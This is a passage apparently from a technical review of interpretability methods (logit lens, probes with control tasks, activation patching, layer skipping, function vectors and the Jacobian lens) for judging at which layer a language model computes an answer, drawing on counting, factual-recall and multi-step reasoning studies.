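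In the counting study *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Gabriel Garcia used 4,320 prompts, each with a passage that mentions an animal 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 times. The passages vary in length and spacing, and also mention similar animals as distractors. For each prompt, Garcia averaged the hidden states at the positions of the mentions and used ridge regression to predict the count from that average. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, $R^2$ peaked at 0.997 and was still 0.992 at the last layer. When Garcia applied the lens to the same averaged states and restricted it to the numbers 1 to 20, its accuracy peaked at 23.4%, at layer 21.

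No position in the model holds such an average, so the output head never has to decode one. At the last token, where the model must answer, the lens reached 41.6% accuracy at layer 26 and 38.6% at the final layer. Probes at that token reached an $R^2$ of 0.99 from layer 2 onward, so the count isn't confined to the positions of the animals. Some of the lens's errors may come from tokenization. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so 12 has no token of its own, and accuracy on that count never exceeded about 10%.

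The cosines between the probe's direction and the output rows for numbers averaged 0.016 and were at most 0.032 at any layer, compared with 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115. On the MMLU exam questions, where the model scores 70%, the cosines with the rows for the answer letters were between 0.31 and 0.48. Garcia concludes that the model encodes the count in a direction that the head doesn't read. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, another study of single-digit counting, reaches the same conclusion.

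These cosines are weaker evidence than they seem. When Garcia fine-tuned the digit rows on counting prompts, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5%, but the average cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, which is still within the range the study calls orthogonal. Such small cosines can evidently matter. Garcia is also inconsistent about what counts as aligned, treating 0.115 as a sign of alignment in the case above but describing the count directions for two prompt formats as nearly orthogonal at 0.114.

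The main repair retrained the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9, 36,864 weights in all. When the model had to choose among these digits, accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. In free generation, accuracy fell from 7.2% to 0%, because the model tends to start with words such as "Let's see", and better digit rows don't help when it is about to write a word. When Garcia allowed only digits during generation, accuracy rose to 59.2%.

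Garcia presents the repair as causal evidence that the digit rows are the bottleneck, but nine rows trained on correct counts are a linear probe on the last hidden state. Their success confirms the regression's finding that the count is linearly decodable there, but adds little evidence about what the original model had computed. Angles also aren't the only obstacle. Tripling the length of the digit rows without changing their direction raised full-vocabulary accuracy from 0% to about 26.5%, the same as when only digits were allowed. Before this change, tokens such as spaces and line breaks had outscored the digits.

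High overall probe accuracy might come mostly from prompts that the model answers correctly. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) therefore also scores its probes on the wrong answers alone. Across seven models, probes on the last layer recovered the true count for 85% to 96% of these wrong answers. Always guessing the most common count would have scored 11% to 26%, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 7%. The probes failed on counts beyond their training range, and the paper does not claim to prove that the head uses the same coordinates as the probe. In a similar task, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) finds that the count can still be decoded at the layer where the wrong answer forms.

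Larger counts may also be harder to tell apart. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that, in two models with about 30 billion parameters, the average states for neighbouring counts were three to six times closer together when the counts were high than when they were low. A regression can achieve a high $R^2$ by following the overall trend, but the head has to distinguish neighbouring counts, such as 11 and 12, to give the right answer.

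### From decodable to computed

An answer is decodable at a layer if some simple formula can predict it from the hidden states on new prompts. It is computed if the model itself has produced a representation of the answer, not just of the information needed to work it out. The prompt already determines the correct count, so a powerful enough probe could take the starting vectors at every position and count the animals itself. Later layers can't add information about the prompt, but they can change the form of that information. A linear probe's success is interesting because a linear formula can do little computation, though it can sometimes do enough to work out the answer itself.

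Garcia's probe already has an $R^2$ of 0.977 at layer 0. Layer 0 here is probably the state after the first layer, which includes one round of attention, because a probe on the last token alone reaches 0.960 there. That score would be impossible from the starting vectors if every prompt ends in the same token. Attention weights add up to 1, so each position receives a weighted average of what the other positions hold. This average can reflect the share of cats among the tokens without being a count of them, and the share is often a good clue to the total.

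Averaging the states over all the mentions may help the probe even more. Suppose each mention's state encodes only its own place in the order, such as first, second or third. With $n$ cats, the average place is $(n+1)/2$, which is 2 for three cats. A linear probe can double this average and subtract 1 to get $n$. The model would have numbered the cats, but the researcher's averaging and the probe would have produced the total.

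*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) deals with a related ambiguity in small models trained to track changing states. A readout shared across nine positions predicted a count with an $R^2$ above 0.99, compared with at most 0.13 for any probe trained on randomly reassigned values. But according to the paper, this doesn't show that a layer converts an average count into a total.

Even an $R^2$ of 0.977 still leaves a typical error of about 0.58 animals, because Garcia's six counts are widely spread, with a variance of about 14.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the right count about 61% of the time. At an $R^2$ of 0.997, the typical error falls to 0.21 and rounding is right about 98% of the time. Within the easy prompts, $R^2$ was only 0.664 at layer 0, against 0.949 at the best layer. So the earliest state seems to contain a rough signal of quantity, which becomes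 much sharper within a few layers. That improvement is better evidence of computation than the high score at layer 0, although it doesn't show that the model holds a total.

Failing to find the answer with a linear probe is also inconclusive, since the answer may be present in nonlinear form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

### Control tasks and probe capacity

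The logit lens has no trained parts, so it can't learn the task. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that it measures alignment with only one projection. Probes are trained and can learn the task themselves, so they need controls. Hewitt and Liang introduced the best-known control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using states from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

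They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The table shows it for three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task but is far better at memorising random labels. Even the linear probe memorises most of them. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

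Selectivity can also change how layers compare, so it matters for any probe curve. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorising easier. Similarly, a probe could beat the lens at early layers because the words of the prompt are easy to read there.

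For questions about capitals, one could assign each country a random capital and train a second probe on these false pairs. If the second probe does as well as the real one on new prompts about the same countries, the real probe's score shows only that the state identifies the country. A stricter test is to keep some countries out of training, but this works only when countries share answers, as they do for continents, because a probe can't output an answer that was not among its training labels.

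Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the test with a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe scored 74.5% on random labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same study indicated the opposite. The random labels depend on word identity, which the hidden states contain, so that information may account for part of the score. Low selectivity makes a high score hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the real property is absent.

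Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that some prefer the simplest probe, so that any success is due to the states rather than the probe, while others prefer the strongest, because a weak one underestimates the information present. A linear probe is the natural choice for comparison with the logit lens because the output head is also linear. A stronger probe might find an answer that no linear output head could read.

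### Shuffled labels and new prompts

Shuffling the labels, as with learned lenses, is a simpler control. In the counting study, probes trained on shuffled labels had an average $R^2$ of −0.04 on one test, against 0.99 with the real labels, so the result isn't due to overfitting. But a probe that relies entirely on shortcuts such as wording or passage length will also pass this control, because shuffling breaks the link between those shortcuts and the labels too.

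*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) has an extreme example of probes that could succeed from wording alone. Its probes on Chameleon-7B distinguished questions about spatial directions from questions about true-or-false logic with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, but the two sets used different words, such as "left" and "right" in one and "and" and "or" in the other. To measure how much the wording gives away, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains the same classifier on short character sequences from the text, without any hidden states. For counting, a text-only baseline could use passage length and the frequency of each word. Word frequencies would be enough to find the count, so a linear probe needs little more than access to the relevant words.

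A probe's control has to test for the shortcut the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a written chain of reasoning help the model when patched into a run without one. States from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases at the layers studied, so they use more than position.

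Testing a probe on new templates shows whether it depends on one form of wording. When the same question appears in several templates, all its versions belong in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can recognise a question from training in its new wording. Nadaf splits the data this way for probes on questions with eight templates each. A probe may also depend on context. In TabPFN, probes recovered the coefficients of a formula when all the data came from one large table, but failed when Gupta, Sethi and Kumar pooled states from separate tables. They suspect that the successful probes recognised which part of the table a row came from and looked up its coefficients.

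A more demanding test changes only one fact in the prompt. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses such changes to distinguish strong decodability from weak. If a red mug was the only target in training, a probe for the target object's position may look accurate while always reporting the mug's position. For counting, one could replace one "dog" with "cat" and check that the prediction rises by one. Passing this test rules out many shortcuts, but the ordinal example above would also pass, because averaging and rescaling the places gives the right total for every count.

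### Evidence that is encoded but not used

Probes can also decode information at positions that no longer contribute to the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count at many image positions, but attention no longer appeared to pass it to the position that gives the answer.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem, in which a model's hidden states encode the right answer but the model doesn't use it. The paper estimated how often this explains errors by two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when they are asked for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. A model that calls a red traffic light green may have this problem, or its hidden states may not encode the red at all.

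To tell these cases apart, researchers applied the logit lens to the image positions showing the object and checked, at every layer, whether the right colour, such as "red", ranked above the others. A small classifier used the scores from all layers to test for evidence of the right colour, and another tested for evidence of the object itself. The classifiers detected both kinds of evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

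The classifiers make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence present, $q$ the share in which the classifiers find none, and $r$ the rate at which they correctly find none when it is missing. Then $q$ is at least $(1-\mu)\,r$, which gives

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{r}$$

$r$ can't be measured directly, so the substitute is how often the classifiers found no evidence after noise was added to the object in each image. This put the lower bounds at 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bounds hold only if the true $r$ is at least as high as the substitute. Suppose a classifier reports evidence for "yellow" whenever it detects a banana, even if the states don't encode the colour. Noise would hide the banana as well as its colour, so the substitute and the bound would both be too high.

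The difficulty here seems to lie in selecting the evidence and moving it to the answer position, so even the lower bounds don't mean that most errors involve a finished answer that the head can't read. The image comes before the question in these models, so the states at its positions can't reflect what the question asks. The researchers also knew from annotations where the object was, while the model had to find it. The output head could rank the right colour highly at those positions. Increasing attention to the object's part of the image corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the classifiers detect something the model can use, but about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained.

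## How to test by intervention when the answer was computed

A lens or a probe only observes a hidden state, so it can't show whether later layers use the information in it. In an intervention, we change the state and measure the effect on the model's output. This lets us test a claim such as "the model has the answer by layer 20", once we define exactly what the claim means.

### What "computed by layer k" means

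The answer is computed by layer $k$ if the hidden state after that layer, at the position where the model is about to answer, meets two conditions. First, copying the state into a run on a different question makes the model give the original question's answer. Second, the layers after $k$ add nothing specific to the question. They may still sharpen the probabilities or convert the state into the output head's coordinates, as long as they would do so in the same way for any question.

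If copying a state into another run produces the answer there, that alone doesn't show that the state already contained the answer, because a state that encodes only the question can have the same effect. Suppose the state after layer 15 encodes "Eiffel Tower" and "which city?" but not yet "Paris". Copying it into another run will still lead to "Paris", because the later layers work out the answer there as they did in the original run.

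To test whether the later layers add anything specific, one can replace what each of them adds at that position with its average addition over many unrelated prompts, $\bar f_j$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_k + \textstyle\sum_{j=k+1}^{L} \bar f_j\big)\Big)$$

Replacing the later layers' additions with a constant is a slightly more lenient readout than the logit lens, which sets them to zero. If the right answer still comes out, the later layers contributed nothing essential on that question. If it doesn't, their only essential contribution may have been a change of coordinates, which a constant can't reproduce.

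A less drastic test takes the state from layer 15 and inserts it after layer 20 of the other run. Layers 16 to 20 then never act on it, so if the model still gives the same answer, that answer didn't depend on those layers. Inserting the state after the last layer is equivalent to the logit lens, so the logit lens is the most demanding version of this test.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching tests whether a state carries the answer. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome".

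The experiment takes three runs. The first processes the source prompt and saves the hidden states. The second processes the target prompt normally, as a baseline. The third processes the target prompt again but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved state, and the remaining layers continue from there.

A common measure of the effect starts from the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", written $d$, and rescales it so that 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch:

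$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{target}}}{d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{target}}}$$

If $d$ is 6 in the source run, −4 in the target run and 1 after the patch, the recovery $R$ is $(1+4)/(6+4) = 0.5$. The model now ranks "Paris" above "Rome", even with a recovery of only half. Some other token may outrank both, so it helps to record the top token too. Curth and colleagues use this measure but set negative values to zero, which hides any patch that pushes the model further from the source answer.

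Researchers learn little from one patch, so they repeat the third run for every layer and for several positions. The table gives invented results for a 32-layer model. In this example, the two landmarks' names have the same number of tokens, and the first row shows the result of patching all the name's tokens together.

| Patch after layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
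| Recovery, landmark's name | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recovery, final token | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rank of "Paris" in the logit lens, final token of the source run | 20,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The values at the ends of both recovery rows follow from the setup. Patching the starting vectors of the name turns the target prompt into the source prompt, and patching the final token after the last layer replaces everything the output head receives. The information moves from the landmark to the final token mostly between layers 8 and 24. By layer 24, the final token's state carries nearly everything that distinguishes the two prompts, but the lens doesn't rank "Paris" first until four layers later, measured at this layer spacing.

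But both prompts call for a location, and the later layers can still get that information from the target prompt. A final state that encoded only "Eiffel Tower" could therefore also lead to "Paris". A stricter test uses a target prompt that calls for something unrelated, such as the chemical symbol for gold.

Curth and colleagues used closely matched prompts to see when information about one fact moves. In family stories made up only of brothers and sisters, they changed a single relation, for example from "brother" to "father", so the correct answer went from "brother" to "uncle". They then patched states from the original story into the changed one. They kept only stories where the edit changed the model's top prediction, whether or not it was correct, because otherwise patching would have nothing to recover. That left up to 30 stories for each model and chain length.

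With longer chains, the pretrained models generally began combining information across positions at earlier layers and used more layers to do it. Full recovery at the final token means that the changed relation has had its effect there and that no later layer brings in conflicting information about it. But the rest of the story is the same in both runs, so later layers could still be collecting other relations. These experiments therefore show which layers move one fact, and the model may finish computing the answer in later layers.

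### What can go wrong with a patch

A patch at the final token changes only that position, so later layers can still read "Colosseum" from earlier positions in the target prompt and bring "Rome" back. The patch may therefore fail even when the patched state already contained "Paris". One remedy is to block attention from the final position to earlier positions after layer $k$ in the source run. If the source run still gives the right answer, the final position needed no more information from the rest of the prompt after layer $k$, although later layers may still have had to compute the answer from what was already there.

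Models can also compensate for a removed component, which researchers call self-repair. If we remove a layer that normally adds "Paris", a later layer may add it instead, and the unchanged output would suggest that the removed layer did nothing. This makes small effects hard to interpret, because a component can matter in the ordinary run even if other components can replace it.

Other interventions have large effects because they disrupt the model's computation generally. Later layers learned to work with the states that occurred in training, and an edited state may be unlike any of them. If the output changes after an edit, the edit may have removed the answer or only caused this general disruption. States from a real run on a similar prompt are safer than zeros or random vectors, but they can still be incompatible with the rest of the target run. A useful control is to patch in the state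 from a third prompt whose answer is also "Rome". If that disturbs the output as well, part of the effect comes from general disruption.

What a successful patch shows depends on the position patched. Lincroft and colleagues moved the state at "Tower", after layer 20, into the Colosseum prompt, and the model's answer changed to "Paris". That position comes before the words that ask for a location, so the patch supplied a landmark or its associations, which the model still had to use to answer. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model had answered by layer 20. Names of different lengths also complicate patching, because the positions in the two prompts no longer match one to one.

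### Deleting and swapping layers

If an answer is complete by layer 20, removing later layers should do little harm. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining. Swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust.

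The first and last layers were exceptions. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the starting vectors, without which the rest of the network receives states it can't handle. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions largely intact. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also found that the first layer was crucial, while deleting any other hardly raised perplexity.

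From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention mostly to nearby tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the context | Other studies' probes improve quickly; the logit lens shows little progress |
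| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate tokens | The lens's KL divergence from the final output falls; neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover information and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become most common |

The third stage begins about halfway through the layers. Neurons that promote tokens are most common about 85% of the way through. Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that the model may process particular kinds of token differently.

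On this account, the logit lens trails the final answer in the first half of the layers because the model is still gathering information and hasn't started turning it into a prediction. In the second half, many components each contribute to the prediction of the next token, which would explain why removing one layer has so little effect. The prediction may therefore still be forming even when the model is robust to losing a single layer.

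Deleting one layer at a time is also weak evidence about the effect of removing all the later layers together, as early exit does. Suppose each of the last 20 layers were essential for a different 5% of tokens. Deleting any one of them would preserve 95% of the predictions, but deleting all 20 could change every prediction. Much ordinary text is also easy to predict, so an average over a million tokens can hide large effects on the few tokens that require working out an answer.

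### Do late layers refine or compute?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at whether later layers build on one another. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of the results come from ten problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer $\ell$ added:

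$$\frac{\lVert f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(\bar h_{\ell-1})\rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\rVert}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the state in the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ added the same thing as it did without the skip. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over positions and problems to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what the later layers added, but skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers refine the probabilities, mostly independently of one another.

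Independence between layers in the second half is good evidence against a long chain of reasoning there, since each step would need the result of the one before. It is weaker evidence that the answer is already present at the midpoint, because several late layers could each look up part of the answer from the same state without depending on one another. A layer's importance for the prediction, measured as the length of the change in the probability vector when the layer is skipped, doesn't show whether the answer was already present either. If skipping a layer lowers the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and the difference goes to a single rival, the change is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.42$, but the answer stays the same. If skipping it lowers the top token from 0.55 to 0.45 and raises the rival from 0.45 to 0.55, the answer changes, but the length is only 0.14.

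Another experiment skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on the tokens after them. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a change at layer 60 can reach later positions only through the 20 layers that remain. But the effect drops suddenly near the middle, at about the depth where the logit lens starts to approach the final output. The late layers thus seem to contribute mainly to predicting the next token.

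Csordás and colleagues also erased information at one position and layer by replacing the state there with an average state. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, erasing a token's state mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards. Tokens used in later steps of the calculation didn't stay important for longer than the others, although one would expect this if the model worked through the steps layer by layer. So by the middle, the model had already taken the information it used from the question. As with patching, this could mean that it had finished the calculation or only that it had gathered the numbers in one place.

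In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to work largely independently. The model began to combine information from earlier positions only at around layer 40, and a single layer moved most of it. It would therefore be badly wrong to assume that this model is finished at half depth.

Researchers also disagree about whether harder questions use more layers. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. With 20 examples per level, the score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in factual questions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this work to Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and again finds that models underuse their depth. It also says the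 field needs better-validated measures of effective depth.

Curth and colleagues did find some dependence on difficulty. They point out that the earlier studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, whereas they control the number of steps in their own stories, which end in a one-token answer. This seems a better way to test when an answer is computed, because many tokens in a long solution require no calculation. Training also matters, since Curth and colleagues found clearer effects after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia on the task, and Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, however, had only a marginal effect.

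The choice of task and score can also change how important late layers look. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for the likelihood of given text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text. Part of the difference may come from accumulated errors. If a deletion changes 5% of tokens, a multiple-choice answer will usually stay the same, but a 200-token solution will contain about ten changed tokens, and one of them may make the final answer wrong.

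### A comparison of lenses up to 70 billion parameters

Pettyjohn and colleagues compared lenses with an intervention on Llama-3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as identifying a person from a description and then recalling a fact about that person. For each question, they took the difference in hidden states between a prompt that named the intermediate person or thing and one that didn't. Adding this difference to the run without the name raised the probability of the correct answer as much as 6.6-fold in the smaller model (from 1.3% to 8.3%) and 5.1-fold in the larger (from 2.9% to 14.6%).

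Pettyjohn and colleagues used the lens to predict the best layer for adding this vector. They read the probability of the answer at each layer for both prompts and chose the layer where the gap was largest. For their main trained lens, a tuned lens with a low-rank map, this was layer 19 in the smaller model and layer 78 in the larger, counting from 0. For the raw lens, it was the last layer in both models. The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain each choice achieved.

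| Model | Multiple of the vector added | Best layer for the intervention | Gain at the trained lens's layer | Gain at the raw lens's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2 | 19 | 100% | 82% |
| 8B | 4 | 17 | 61% | 34% |
| 70B | 2 | 78 | 100% | 95% |
| 70B | 4 | 77 | 82% | 66% |

The trained lens chose better in every row, but its advantage exists only when the added vector is stronger than the real difference between the two prompts. Adding the vector once worked best at the last layer, because adding the full difference there reproduces the output for the prompt that names the person. The best layer therefore depends on the strength of the intervention, so it can't be the layer where the model computes the answer. Strong additions also did a lot of damage. In the 8B model, adding four times the vector changed the top token on 95% of the examples at the last layer and on 83% at layer 19.

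The result also depends on how one trains the lens. Over three training runs on the 8B model, the main lens peaked at layer 18 or 19 each time. A standard tuned lens peaked at layers 22, 24 and 31, and a lens trained only on the most probable tokens peaked at the last layer twice and at layer 10 once. On an easier set of questions for the 70B model, even the main lens peaked at the last layer, although interventions worked best at layer 55. The evidence that trained lenses peak where interventions work is therefore limited to one kind of lens and one set of questions.

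In the replication, the raw lens had mixed results on other tasks. For detecting prompt injections, it did slightly better than the trained lens on average over ten tasks at 8B (0.920 against 0.893) and slightly worse at 70B (0.862 against 0.889). It was less reliable for locating the commitment layer. On GPT-2, its estimate was within one layer of the standard tuned lens's on only 45% of examples, compared with 69% to 77% for the low-rank lenses.

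### Function vectors

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when added to a hidden state. Nadaf calculated such vectors for 12 tasks, including naming capitals, forming plurals and giving a word's first letter. Each vector is the average final-token state over 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the average over 15 prompts without any. Nadaf then added a multiple of each vector to the state on new prompts without examples.

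Adding the capitals vector to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 4 made the model answer with up to 88% accuracy. But when Nadaf applied the logit lens to the model's states without the vector, the correct token was among the top ten on at most 5.6% of questions at any layer. In the main analysis of 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf counted a method as working if its accuracy exceeded 10%. The vector worked and the lens failed in 10 combinations, and the reverse was true in 3.

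Decoding the vectors gave mostly meaningless word fragments, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. This makes sense because the same vector produces "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't contain either answer. Nadaf interprets the vectors as instructions, roughly "give the capital", which the later layers carry out. If so, a successful intervention at layer 4 is no evidence that the model has the answer there, since the later layers still have to do nearly all the computation.

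The gap between steering and reading may be smaller than the scores suggest. The lens scores come from runs without the vector, so they can't show whether the answer was readable once the vector was added. Nadaf also read the states after adding it. On the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correct token was among the top ten on at most 7.8% of questions at any layer. But the lens must reproduce the model's output at the last layer, and that output was correct far more often. Either these readings left out the last layer, or the two scores count different things.

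Steering passed if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to show the answer's first token as the next token. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but might fail the lens test. The lens test might also miss a correct answer if it looked up "Paris" without its leading space. On Mistral's instruction-tuned model, by contrast, the share of readable answers on the colour task rose from 1.2% to 91.8% after steering. Nadaf proposes that vectors work through different mechanisms in different model families, but one would first have to rule out differences in how the models tokenize and format their answers.

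A small neural network trained on the unsteered states recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 unreadable cases. The clearest case was the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, where the network's top ten guesses included the correct letter 91% of the time, against 35% for a control trained on shuffled labels. The states in that case contained information about the letter that didn't appear in the output head's predictions. The other five cases may involve information that is harder to decode or answers that the unsteered model never computes.

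### Errors in both directions

A lens can reveal information that has no effect on the answer, and an intervention can work through information that no lens reveals. Both problems appear in the toxicity experiments by Pettyjohn and colleagues. Across six kinds of reading point in the 8B model, the amount of toxic language the lens showed had a rank correlation of −0.43 with how much an intervention at that point reduced toxic language. The lens showed plenty of toxic language in the inputs to the perceptron layers, but modifying those inputs made the model's text more toxic.

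Each test can also go wrong in its own way when one uses it to decide whether an answer is computed by layer $k$:

| Test | Why it may say "yes" too early | Why it may say "no" too late |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | A common default guess happens to be right | The answer is in coordinates the head can't read |
| Tuned lens or probe | The trained map works out the last step itself | The answer is in a form the map can't decode |
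| Patching the final token | The state carries the question, and later layers answer it | Later layers bring back the target prompt's own answer |
| Skipping later layers | Other layers take over the missing work | The edited state disrupts the output head |
| Adding a function vector | The vector gives an instruction that later layers carry out | The vector is too weak, or so strong that it causes damage |

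The tests err in different ways, so their disagreements are informative. If patching the final token works from layer 16 but the lens shows the answer only at layer 28, the information needed for the answer was in place by layer 16, and the model could have computed the answer at any point in between. Researchers can narrow this down by inserting the layer-16 state at successively later layers of the other run, or by changing the state along the direction a lens reads, as they have done with the J-lens. If the layer-16 state still gives the right answer when inserted after layer 24, the model didn't need layers 17 to 24 to compute it. If the inserted state gives the wrong answer, the cause may be missing computation or a change of coordinates, and researchers can try again after translating the state with a map fitted on unrelated prompts.

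## How to read the intermediate steps of a multi-step answer

A final answer can appear late in the logit lens because the model has to work out something else first. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model can't look up the number of legs until it has identified the animal. At a layer where the state encodes "spider" but not yet "8", a readout without "8" is accurate. In an accuracy curve, that layer still counts as a miss, just like a layer that encodes "8" in coordinates the head can't read.

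Looking for the intermediate step helps tell these cases apart. If the lag comes from unfinished computation, "spider" should be readable at earlier layers than "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model should also change the answer to "6", and should work at earlier layers than replacing the answer directly.

A first step that finishes late can also make the answer wrong. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues studied questions such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". They found that models identified John Lennon in fairly early layers and Yoko Ono only in later ones. By the time the model has identified Lennon, the state may have passed the layers that store the fact the second step needs. To test this, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model ran the layers in between again. For many questions the model had got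 wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one will succeed, but the result still suggests that some errors occur because too few layers remain for the second step.

### The J-lens

Finding "spider" requires a readout that isn't trained to predict the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced one, the Jacobian lens (or J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

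It is based on the effect of small changes. If one nudges the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, the final hidden states at that position and at later ones shift slightly. For a small enough nudge, the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the Jacobian is the matrix that relates the two. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in dimension $i$ of the final state per unit of change in dimension $j$ of the earlier state. The J-lens uses an average of these matrices:

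$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over all starting positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. This gives one matrix per layer, which stays the same for every input. The readout is then

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

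If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, this is the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the state just before the last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

Averaging over many contexts makes intermediate steps visible. Suppose that strengthening the "spider" part of a state by one unit raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in every context, and also raises the logit of "8" by 4 in the 1% of contexts that ask about legs. Averaged over all contexts, the effect on "8" is only 0.04, so the J-lens gives "spider" even on the prompt about legs. Averaging does not remove associations that hold in most contexts, so the J-lens can still mix a concept with others that often occur with it.

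Computing the matrix takes one backward pass through the model per dimension and prompt, but no training. In the paper's tests, ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to find intermediate steps better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The J-lens can only show concepts that are single tokens, so for the intermediate step "photosynthesis" it shows, at best, the fragment "phot".

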